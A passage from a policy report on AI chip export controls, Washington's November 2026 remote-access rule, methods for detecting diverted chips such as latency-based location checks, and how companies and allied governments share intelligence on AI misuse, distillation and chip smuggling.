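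Its replacement as an offer to allies, Pax Silica, was much looser. The State Department launched this declaration on secure supply chains for AI, from minerals to data centres, in December 2025. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were early signatories, and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026. Signatories promise to cooperate, but the declaration contains no control list, common licensing policy or penalty for selling. It is best understood as an investment and supply club, which might one day give members benefits they could lose.

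In the same month, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped as of May, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. The approvals therefore had little commercial effect, but they may have done considerable diplomatic damage, because American officials were also asking Dutch and Japanese companies to forgo Chinese orders for machines. Park writes that reports of disagreement inside the administration over such sales made the American effort less credible.

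The Commerce Department also drafted a broader rule that would have tied the conditions of a chip sale to the amount of compute involved, but withdrew it in March 2026. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* found in 2026 that the government had made no substantive update to its controls on semiconductors and chipmaking equipment since December 2024.

Congress has tried to fill the gap, and the most important bill for the allies is the MATCH Act, which members introduced in April 2026 and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved that month. It would give the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers of chip-making tools 150 days to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers. If they fail, the Bureau of Industry and Security must extend American jurisdiction to all allied tools built with American technology, according to FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment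 of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an advocacy group's endorsement of the bill. Ricketts's office says the bill includes a national security waiver if diplomats need more time. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) also asks officials to assess incentives for allies, but it sets a deadline only for the penalty.

The MATCH Act would probably produce matching rules faster than further persuasion would. It might not produce matching enforcement, because Dutch and Japanese officials would have to police sales that their governments had restricted under threat.

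Eastland reports, citing unnamed sources, that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach the measure to the annual defence bill. By then lawmakers had softened one provision, so companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China rather than being banned outright from doing so. The package also included two other bills. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track chips sent abroad. The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200. Eastland says the block would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a revised version with a permanent ban. None of the three was yet law. A year earlier Nvidia and the White House had got a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed from that year's defence bill.

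### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November the Commerce Department issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, an interim final rule that took effect three days later and is open for comment until 19 January 2027. The rule controls data centres that rent to Chinese companies and requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The department says these countries present a higher than normal risk that chips will be diverted to buyers or places it has not approved. It acted after allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, had helped provide restricted chips to China. The Commerce Secretary may add other countries later, according to A&O Shearman.

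None of the five is an important maker of AI chips, so they pose a different problem from the suppliers. Chips pass through these countries, or Chinese companies rent them there. But the rule combines reward and punishment in much the same way. Officials reviewing an application consider how effective the destination's export controls are and how well it works with the bureau on enforcement. Washington will also monitor countries that tolerate evasion and consider measures including import restrictions, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. A government that wants chips for its data centres now has a reason to build a stronger customs service.

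The burden falls mainly on local companies. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, which creates what The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* calls a "two-tier operating environment". Amazon, Microsoft and Google can keep building in Singapore while a local competitor waits for a licence. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, expects delays of months for new projects by companies with Chinese links. He says in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* that lenders won't finance a data centre without knowing when its chips will arrive. Washington can fairly argue that American companies are easier for it to supervise, but the exemption still moves business to them from the countries whose help it needs.

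Both of the most exposed governments have so far chosen to cooperate. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country does not enforce other countries' export controls but would help the US carry out checks there and act against businesses that use Singapore to get around the controls, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's reported revenue in 2025 but used only 1 per cent of the chips. Wong disputed what the sales figures appear to show, saying that most of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country.

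Malaysia has also promised to comply. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*, the Malaysian bank CIMB estimates that growth could be 0.19 percentage points lower in 2027 if data centres suffer six months of disruption and developers postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction. An economy growing at about 5 per cent could tolerate this worst case, but it would be much harder on a data-centre operator whose customers are Chinese.

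The same rule treats several signatories of Pax Silica as risks. Singapore is on the list of five, and shipments to the United Arab Emirates need a licence unless every party involved is preapproved. Israeli chip designers can't qualify for the "authorized" status that eases dealings with factories, so those without separate approval face immediate disruption, according to Holland & Knight. Signing the declaration evidently did not exempt these countries, and other governments will notice that when Washington next asks them to join an agreement.

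### China's objection and its own controls

China's government says the controls are an attempt to hold the country back. Its foreign ministry called the November rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Chen Hong of East China Normal University used the phrase "technological containment" in the state-run Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* and attributed the timing to domestic pressure and rivalry between American departments.

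The best evidence for the charge that export controls are meant to preserve an American lead comes from American officials. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said the United States was a couple of years ahead of China in chips and added, "No way are we going to let them catch up." In November 2026 Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Making sales depend on how far a chip has fallen behind is plainly meant to preserve that lead.

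American officials reply that the lead matters for security and that narrower controls did not work. CSIS reports that for years the United States blocked chip sales to buyers openly tied to the Chinese military but allowed commercial sales, and shell companies bought the chips for the military. That is a good reason for controls on the whole country, because an official cannot tell from an order form who will eventually use a chip. American officials present the November rule as extending the same logic to rented chips. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content. China is right that the controls aim to slow its AI industry, but that does not make the military concern a pretext.

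China's complaint about long-arm jurisdiction is weaker because it has copied the method. According to CSIS, China has passed at least five laws on economic security since 2020 and can now apply export controls to particular countries and to goods outside its territory. In October 2025 it announced controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, that would have covered some foreign products containing as little as 0.1 per cent of Chinese material by value. Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff. Within weeks the two governments agreed a truce in which China paused the new controls and the United States suspended a rule that extended its blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies.

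China had also banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, in retaliation for that month's chip controls. It produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, which chipmakers use. Beijing suspended the ban under the truce and on 24 November 2026 extended the suspension to 27 January, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). The pause on the rare-earth controls expires on 10 January. Chinese protests have achieved less than the country's export controls, which Bloomberg's reporting in the same article credits with helping to make Washington back down in 2025.

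These minerals also change the supplier's calculation. Suppose China punishes country A in the example by 2 points whenever it withholds the machine. A then gains only 2 points from withholding if B also withholds, and loses 2 if B sells, so the fine needed to reliably stop A from selling rises from 3 points to 5. Beijing has threatened allied governments in roughly this way. Its ambassador to the Netherlands warned that China "won't just swallow" Dutch alignment with American controls. An accord would therefore have to protect members against retaliation, for instance with shared mineral stocks or a promise to buy from any member that loses its Chinese customers. Pax Silica covers minerals but does not oblige anyone to share them.

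China has not retaliated against the November rule. Zhou Mi, a researcher at its Commerce Ministry, told Bloomberg that "we're having some patience for the US" and that China still had many options (Hindustan Times, *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that China would rent nearly a third of its advanced compute abroad by the end of 2027, so strict enforcement would hurt China. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit pointed to the MATCH Act as a test of China's patience. If Congress passes it with the defence bill, the 150-day period for the Netherlands and Japan will begin around when China must decide whether to extend its pauses on mineral controls.

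## Detecting chips that have been diverted

Suppliers can agree to keep AI chips from a rival and still fail if their customers pass the chips on. Members of an accord therefore need to find out where chips go after the sale. This is harder than refusing a licence because the evidence is spread across many companies in several countries.

### From the maker to the data centre

Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that will use them. It sells others to server builders such as Supermicro, Dell and Lenovo, which may sell to the user or to one of a few large distributors. The distributors usually supply resellers, most of them small firms around the world. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines what an official or auditor could start checking along this chain within about a year.

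Each handover of chips leaves records. The exporter has a licence and a customs filing naming the buyer, the carrier has tracking data, and the warehouse and data centre log what they receive. An auditor can pick chips at random and compare their records. If a licence covers 2,000 chips for a data centre that logged the arrival of only 1,200, the other 800 are unaccounted for. Avellar and Grunewald rate this check's effectiveness as low because documents can be false. Chips are also harder to follow after the first sale. Nvidia and the server builders are liable for a reseller's actions only if they knew it meant to divert the chips, though they may not ignore warning signs, and American officials can't easily see a foreign reseller's books.

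An inspector can instead visit the data centre, count the chips and read their serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald rate such visits highly, but the Bureau of Industry and Security lacks the budget to make them routine. The inspector also has to know how many chips should be there. Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the allegations that preceded the November rule, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg, while Nvidia found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 on its own visits. Either about 50,000 chips were somewhere else or one of the counts was wrong. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the company "counted every one", and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. American and Singaporean investigators had spent more than a year on the case by November 2026.

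A cheaper method is to ask owners to send in particular chips, picked at random by serial number, within a day or two. Avellar and Grunewald suggest American embassies as the place to receive them. If a company has resold a tenth of its chips, a request for 30 has about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of those. If it has resold only one in a hundred, the chance falls to 26 per cent, so the method works best against large diversions. The bureau would also have to create a central register of who owns which chip. Avellar and Grunewald expect the method to be highly effective, but that is their judgement, not the result of a trial.

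### How many chips have reached China

*Diversion and resale* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had moved chips into China with the combined computing power of about 660,000 Nvidia H100s. The 90 per cent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and the central figure would be about a third of China's AI compute. The estimate does not include chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

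Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. The first method added up the known cases from 2024 and 2025, which come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced that number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then scaled it up to account for undiscovered cases. The second method multiplied the likely number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells, then added an allowance for deals that bypass those sellers. The first method gave a median of 530,000 and the second gave 700,000. The published figure combines the two sets of results.

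The weakest input is the share of diversion that investigators and journalists have detected. Epoch AI assumes about 25 per cent, with a range of 10 to 80, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the known cases came to 150,000 after the discounts, a detection rate of 10 per cent would imply a total of 1.5 million, while a rate of 80 per cent would imply fewer than 190,000. Two cases that were unproven when Epoch AI wrote, Supermicro and Megaspeed, also make up almost nine-tenths of the 282,000.

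Other estimates are similar, but they are not independent of Epoch AI's. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Starting from that figure, an analyst at ChinaTalk later estimated a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also reused part of the CNAS model, so the agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. Even the bottom of Epoch AI's range is higher than the roughly 220,000 H100-equivalents that China bought legally as H20s before the US restricted them in April 2025.

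Courts have confirmed much less. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes Operation Gatekeeper, which American prosecutors announced in December 2025. A Houston company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty that October to smuggling and unlawful exports. Over about seven months, the owner and others had used false paperwork to export or try to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. The authorities seized chips and cash worth more than $50 million. They also charged two other businessmen, but the claims against those two were still only allegations.

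The Supermicro case is much larger. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 prosecutors charged one of the company's co-founders and two other men with conspiring to smuggle about 2.5 billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China through a Southeast Asian company. They did not accuse Supermicro itself. According to Epoch AI, the indictment explicitly states only that servers worth 510 million dollars reached China, although other passages suggest that most of the 2.5 billion dollars' worth did. Prosecutors allege that the defendants deceived inspectors, so Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to check that the equipment works and that the people showing them round are who they claim to be.

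### What each kind of evidence reveals

Epoch AI's figures for its two largest cases imply a price of 15,000 to 18,000 dollars per H100-equivalent. At that price, the diverted chips in its central estimate are worth about 10 to 12 billion dollars. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit research group, searched open shipping records from 2023 to 2025 and found 50 diverted shipments worth 13.4 million dollars, about a tenth of one per cent of that value. The Hao Global plea deal covers 1,776 H100s thought to have reached China, about 0.3 per cent of the estimated total number of diverted chips.

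Diverted chips may also show up as a gap between two countries' customs records. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded 3.8 billion dollars of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only 0.6 billion dollars of exports. If the whole gap were smuggled chips, it would be roughly 30 per cent of the total. But trade figures can disagree for reasons other than smuggling, and investigators can't tell from a national total which company to visit. The public allegations would come to about 43 per cent if every one were true. These percentages can't be added up because the same chips may appear in several of the sources.

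Insiders may know about a diversion that every document conceals, though nobody has estimated how much they could reveal. A former employee's letter exposed the Toshiba Machine sale to the Soviet Union. In 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

### Timing a chip's reply

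A chip can also provide evidence of its own location. Modern AI chips hold a secret cryptographic key, with which they can sign a message to prove their identity. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, explains how to combine this with a timing check. A server at a known place sends the chip a fresh challenge. The chip signs it and returns it, and the server checks the signature and measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

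Maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal travels for at most 5 milliseconds in each direction. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, or 200 km per millisecond, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km. The real distance is usually shorter, because the chip takes time to reply and cables rarely run straight.

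IAPS gives an example with a server in Osaka. A message from a data centre in Tokyo takes 4.665 milliseconds one way, so at fibre speed the chip is within 933 km of the server, which rules out China. A message from Shanghai takes 24.24 milliseconds, which allows 4,848 km and rules out very little. If the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum instead, the limit for the Tokyo chip would be almost 1,400 km, just enough to reach Shanghai. A verifier who makes no assumptions about the cables therefore needs servers closer to the chips. IAPS thinks several dozen servers would be enough for the whole world.

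A short delay proves that whatever holds the chip's key was inside the circle when it replied. It doesn't show who is using the chip or for what, so a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents would pass. A nearby chip can also have a long delay. IAPS found that a message took about as long between Seoul and Shanghai as between Seoul and Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far away. Chips in a crate or a warehouse can't reply at all. Officials can use short delays to clear chips and long ones to decide where to look next.

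The method also depends on the key staying secret. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip could extract the key. They propose recognising chips by their hardware characteristics instead, which worked up to 100 per cent of the time in small tests.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The Chip Security Act, one of the three measures awaiting a vote with the defence bill in December 2026, would require some form of tracking. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March. The Trump administration had discussed the three measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

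Under the committee's version, the Commerce Department would have to require location verification for advanced AI chips sent abroad, using "feasible and appropriate" techniques. Chipmakers would have to report credible information about diversion, and the department would study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Eastland says the December measure requires either location tracking or inventory monitoring. If that is the final wording, a company might be able to comply without timing checks.

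Nvidia has built a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that customers install to monitor their chips and that can estimate the chips' locations from communication delays. In early November Nvidia began requiring it for Southeast Asian cloud companies that wanted to be official partners. At the end of the month it extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Megaspeed alone imported more than that. Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery but has not said what happens to customers who refuse. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026) reports that earlier in 2026 Nvidia removed half of the Asian companies it had approved in advance to buy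 its chips. Another company, GeoComply, advertises timing checks for AI chips in its sales material, *Location verification for export controls*.

Nvidia now requires chip tracking, and researchers had already demonstrated a basic version on H100s. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, a position that is now harder to maintain. But a demonstration with a willing owner is weak evidence of how well the check would work on an owner determined to cheat.

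China's cybersecurity regulator worries that location features could give Washington a way into Chinese systems. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that Nvidia denies this and that security specialists say developers can build the location check without weakening the chip. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) reports that Nvidia also says its chips have no remote off-switch. The suspicion is understandable, because IAPS itself suggests that regulators might one day disable chips in forbidden places. To address it, a law could ban remote shutdown, and independent engineers could inspect the code.

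Timing checks are easier to defend on privacy grounds than Fleet Intelligence. A timing check needs only the chip's identity and the delay, and IAPS says it places a chip within about 10 to 1,000 km. Fleet Intelligence also records how heavily the chips are used and how much power they draw. By default, customers don't have to share their locations with Nvidia or the US government, according to Infobae, but the new rule for neoclouds lets Nvidia verify locations during government inspections.

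Nvidia could also lose sales if foreign buyers prefer chips without tracking. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the system would cost under 1 million dollars for the chips' built-in software and 2.5 to 12.5 million dollars a year for the servers, which is trivial compared with Nvidia's revenue. Buyers also have few alternatives for now, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. IAPS argues that tracking could even increase sales by reducing the need for export bans on whole countries. That benefit depends on the US government loosening its rules for chips that pass the checks, and the descriptions of the Chip Security Act include no commitment to do so.

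### What partner governments would add

Much of the evidence is outside American jurisdiction. Avellar and Grunewald say that tracking chips after a foreign company buys them may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments. The United States has sought such help case by case. According to Fortune (2025), Malaysia's trade minister said in March 2025 that the United States had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and he formed a task force to tighten the rules.

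An accord could make detecting diverted chips routine by creating a shared list of end users, with each buyer's owners, sites and approved number of chips. Suppose a data centre buys 4,000 chips from an American server builder and 4,000 from a reseller in a second member country. An inspector who found only 5,000 chips there would see nothing wrong if they had just one seller's records, but could tell from the shared list that 3,000 were missing.

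Members could also inspect data centres on their own territory to a common standard and send the results to the exporting government. This would be cheaper than flying in American officials and probably more acceptable to the host. Where national statistics show a gap, customs services could compare individual shipments to identify which companies to visit. Members could also host the timing servers, so that foreign buyers would not have to report their location to Nvidia or Washington.

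The host governments would have to investigate companies that bring them investment and jobs, and some will be slow to do it. They also have little time to act before the chips reach China, where selling them is not illegal, as Epoch AI notes, and where the authorities have no reason to help find them.

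## How allies and companies share intelligence on illicit AI activity

Companies hold much of the first evidence of illicit AI activity, while governments have secret intelligence about who the customers really are and can arrest or sanction them. A useful warning often requires information from both, and some of that information is lost each time someone passes the warning on.

### One report, from detection to action

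In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its coding tool, Claude Code. It concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, was using the tool to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A few of the attempts succeeded. Over the next ten days, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company investigated the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. It could see only how the group used Claude, so its view of the campaign remained incomplete.

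Before sharing anything, a company has to separate the attackers' data from everybody else's, because its logs may contain victims' passwords, stolen files and the names of innocent people. This leaves mostly technical indicators, such as internet addresses and domain names, that others can search for in their own records. Sorting the data probably takes hours if software does most of it and days if lawyers have to read the files. The indicators are easy to misread without the surrounding conversations. In a later case, Anthropic found a reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed illicit traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Blocking the network's addresses would have cut off those customers too.

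The public account of GTG-1002 doesn't cover what governments did with the information, so the next steps are hypothetical. Suppose an intelligence agency has intercepted a message that links one of the addresses to a military unit. Adding the message to the report lets the agency attribute the activity to that unit, but it also makes the report secret, because a reader could work out whose messages the agency was reading. Most of the company's staff then can't see the finished report, although they are the people most likely to spot a mistake in it. Finding the intercept may take minutes, but a confident attribution often takes weeks or months.

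Anthropic first wrote that the attackers' system had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. Anyone reading the public report can see the correction. If an agency had copied the wrong figure into a secret report, it would have had to trace every recipient to correct it.

Officials then write a version for allies, often by drawing a line across the report and putting only what they can share below it. Intelligence agencies call the shareable part a tearline. The text above the line might include the unit's name and how the agency knows, while the tearline contains only twelve addresses and the fact that a state-sponsored group uses them. The ally can block the addresses but doesn't see the evidence behind the warning. An urgent tearline may take a day or two, whereas a public statement that several agencies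 have to approve can take months.

Finally, an ally's cyber-defence agency sends the addresses to banks and hospitals, which check their networks, but by then the attackers may have switched to new ones. Anthropic published its account on 13 November, about two months after it first noticed the group, which is fairly quick for a public report but much too slow for a list of addresses. Several security researchers also complained that the report gave no indicators to look for. A description of a group's habits stays useful for longer, because habits are harder to change than addresses. Companies and agencies would therefore do better to send provisional indicators at once and the analysis later.

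### Who may pass it on

The closest intelligence partnership is the Five Eyes, made up of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It grew out of a 1946 agreement between the United States and Britain to exchange intelligence from foreign communications. The five countries share that material by default, with exceptions at a member's request.

Even among the five, a recipient may pass intelligence on only with the supplier's consent, a rule called originator control. If Washington tells Britain that a company in Kuala Lumpur is a front, Britain can't tell Malaysia until Washington agrees. Sharing a report that combines material from several agencies requires consent from each. If three agencies each agree four times out of five and decide independently, all three agree about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). Whoever writes the report can leave out the disputed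 material, but the report may not be convincing without it.

The argument for the rule is that suppliers can't foresee how others will use their information. Canada's federal police gave American officials inaccurate information about Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer, without attaching the usual written restrictions on its use. The Americans detained him in New York in 2002 and sent him to Syria, where his jailers tortured him. A Canadian inquiry later found that the Americans had very likely relied on the information. The restrictions would have required the Americans to ask Canada before using it this way, though that might not have saved him.

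The Five Eyes' limited membership is a bigger problem for AI than the consent rule. Apart from the United States, the group includes none of the chip and machine suppliers that an export accord would need. It also includes none of the Southeast Asian countries that Washington considers diversion risks. Warnings about smuggled chips are most useful in these supplier and Southeast Asian countries, but sharing intelligence with each one requires a separate arrangement.

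The five countries' cyber agencies often issue warnings together, as they did in May 2023 about a Chinese group inside American infrastructure networks. But three American agencies issued the September 2026 advisory on distillation alone, perhaps because the victims were American companies. China's Commerce Ministry replied that Washington was using security agencies to protect private commercial interests, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). That charge would have been harder to make if Japanese or British agencies had also examined the evidence and signed the advisory.

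### Misuse and stolen weights

Developers usually see criminal misuse of their models first, and they can share different details with different groups. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps on which AI personas posed as people. The personas talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks of April 2026. Anthropic published web addresses and app names connected with the operation, which gave the public enough to recognise the apps. It privately gave details of the studio's app-store accounts to Apple and Google, which could remove the apps, and told other AI developers how the studio was using their models.

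Allies and companies usually have less to share about stolen weights. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reports that Google's threat-intelligence group counts weights among the valuable targets for spies and extortionists, but it gives no example of a successful theft. The clearest public case of a developer losing control of its weights is a leak. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove copies and told them what to look for, but it could do nothing about copies that people had already saved.

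A warning about a stolen model needs to arrive before the thief makes more copies, which may happen within hours. The developer could send cloud companies a digital fingerprint of the files to compare with what their customers upload. The fingerprint reveals nothing about customers or how the model works, so sharing it needs little legal review. But it won't match if the thief changes the files even slightly, and a developer that waits until it is sure will probably send the warning too late.

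### Distillation, from February to September 2026

The best public record of who shared information with whom concerns distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says the company was sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. In some cases industry partners told Anthropic they had seen the same actors on their own platforms, which supported its attribution.

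Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that, by April, the three companies were sharing information about distillation through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. In July, American officials raised the subject with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitment, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

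The American advisory followed on 8 September, 28 weeks after Anthropic's disclosure. The agencies said the activity had begun by late 2024, almost two years before their public warning. The agencies urged model developers, cloud platforms and services that resell access to share intelligence with one another, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Three of the largest developers had been doing part of this since at least April.

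The sharing doesn't seem to have stopped the copying. In September Anthropic said it had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese developers, and it counted over 151 million exchanges from Alibaba alone between May and July. Better detection may account for some of the increase since February. Chinese developers also turned to Google's Gemini after Anthropic and OpenAI cracked down, according to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*. Google was in the sharing group and had presumably received warnings, but warnings are only part of a defence, and copyists tend to choose whichever good model is easiest to reach. Anthropic saw this when employees of Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, switched from Anthropic's best-protected public model to an older one and to a competitor's.

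Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic's evidence for its attributions includes account data that it says matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but others can't inspect that data, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. The case is much stronger when several developers find the same pattern independently, which is one of the better arguments for having them share their findings.

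### Front companies that buy chips

In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over Dell and Supermicro servers. Prosecutors alleged the men had lied to suppliers about who would use the equipment. In one instance, the stated user was a company called Luxuriate Your Life. Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said the servers in the case were worth about $390 million, might contain Nvidia chips and had gone on to Malaysia.

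No single government could have put the case together from its own records. Singaporean investigators, acting on an anonymous tip, could question the buyers, but they had to ask Washington whether the servers contained controlled chips, and they asked Malaysia to help trace the servers.

Export-enforcement agencies have some standing arrangements to share intelligence. The Five Eyes countries agreed in 2023 to coordinate their enforcement, at first mainly against Russia. In 2024 the United States began a similar effort with Japan and South Korea to protect sensitive technology. Officials can use these channels to compare suspect companies, shipping routes and recent cases. Singapore and Malaysia are in neither group, so an investigator there still depends on direct requests.

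The US State Department plans to fund a system for checking the credentials of shippers and the origin of chips and minerals, as part of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain declaration. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system will begin as a pilot with Panama's ports and customs service and expand to other members if it works. Its stated purpose is to speed up shipping, but customs officers could also use the records to identify missing shipments.

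A tip may be enough for customs officers to open a container, but prosecutors need evidence that a defendant can challenge in court, so an intelligence agency may refuse to let them use its material. Formal requests to another country for evidence are slow. In 2013 a review panel appointed by President Obama found that such requests to the United States, including those for online records, took about ten months on average.

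### What the Frontier Model Forum does

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange in which everyone both gives and receives. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority after an event that meets a defined threshold, usually because the law requires it. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it. In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic was responding when it banned accounts and sharing when it passed findings to industry. A reporting duty would have required Anthropic to notify a particular authority by a deadline.

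Combining voluntary sharing with mandatory reporting can discourage companies from sharing. If telling competitors about a near miss triggers a legal duty to report it, a company's lawyers will tell it to keep quiet. The Forum therefore wants separate channels for sharing and reporting, and it takes no part in mandatory reporting itself. This argument suits its members, who would rather share voluntarily than answer to a regulator. But it is sound as far as it goes, and a government could accept it while still requiring reports of serious incidents. The Forum also warns that an authority may lack the staff to act on the reports it receives.

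The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Their experts and lawyers had spent about a year defining its scope, according to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats of unauthorised access or manipulation, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. Members may use what they receive only for specified safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or testing models.

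The Forum says the first year produced concrete improvements in members' safety and security, but it gives no figures, so outsiders can't judge how much the exchange achieved. The membership is also incomplete. Grok's developer is not a member, although the American agencies listed Grok among the models that Chinese companies had copied. Nvidia is not a member either, although it knows more about chip buyers than any of the six members. In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments, so a member that wanted to warn a government generally had to do it on its own.

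### The government AI institutes and the G7

Several governments have AI institutes that test models, and in 2024 these institutes formed an international network. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The network includes three important Asian partners that are outside the Five Eyes. Its members have tested models together and mostly share test methods and results, but they aren't set up to exchange secret reports about smugglers or spies.

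Direct contact between an institute and a developer can be fast. In 2025 the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), told OpenAI about security flaws in one of its products, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Neither side had to share customer data or get an ally's permission. CAISI now has agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

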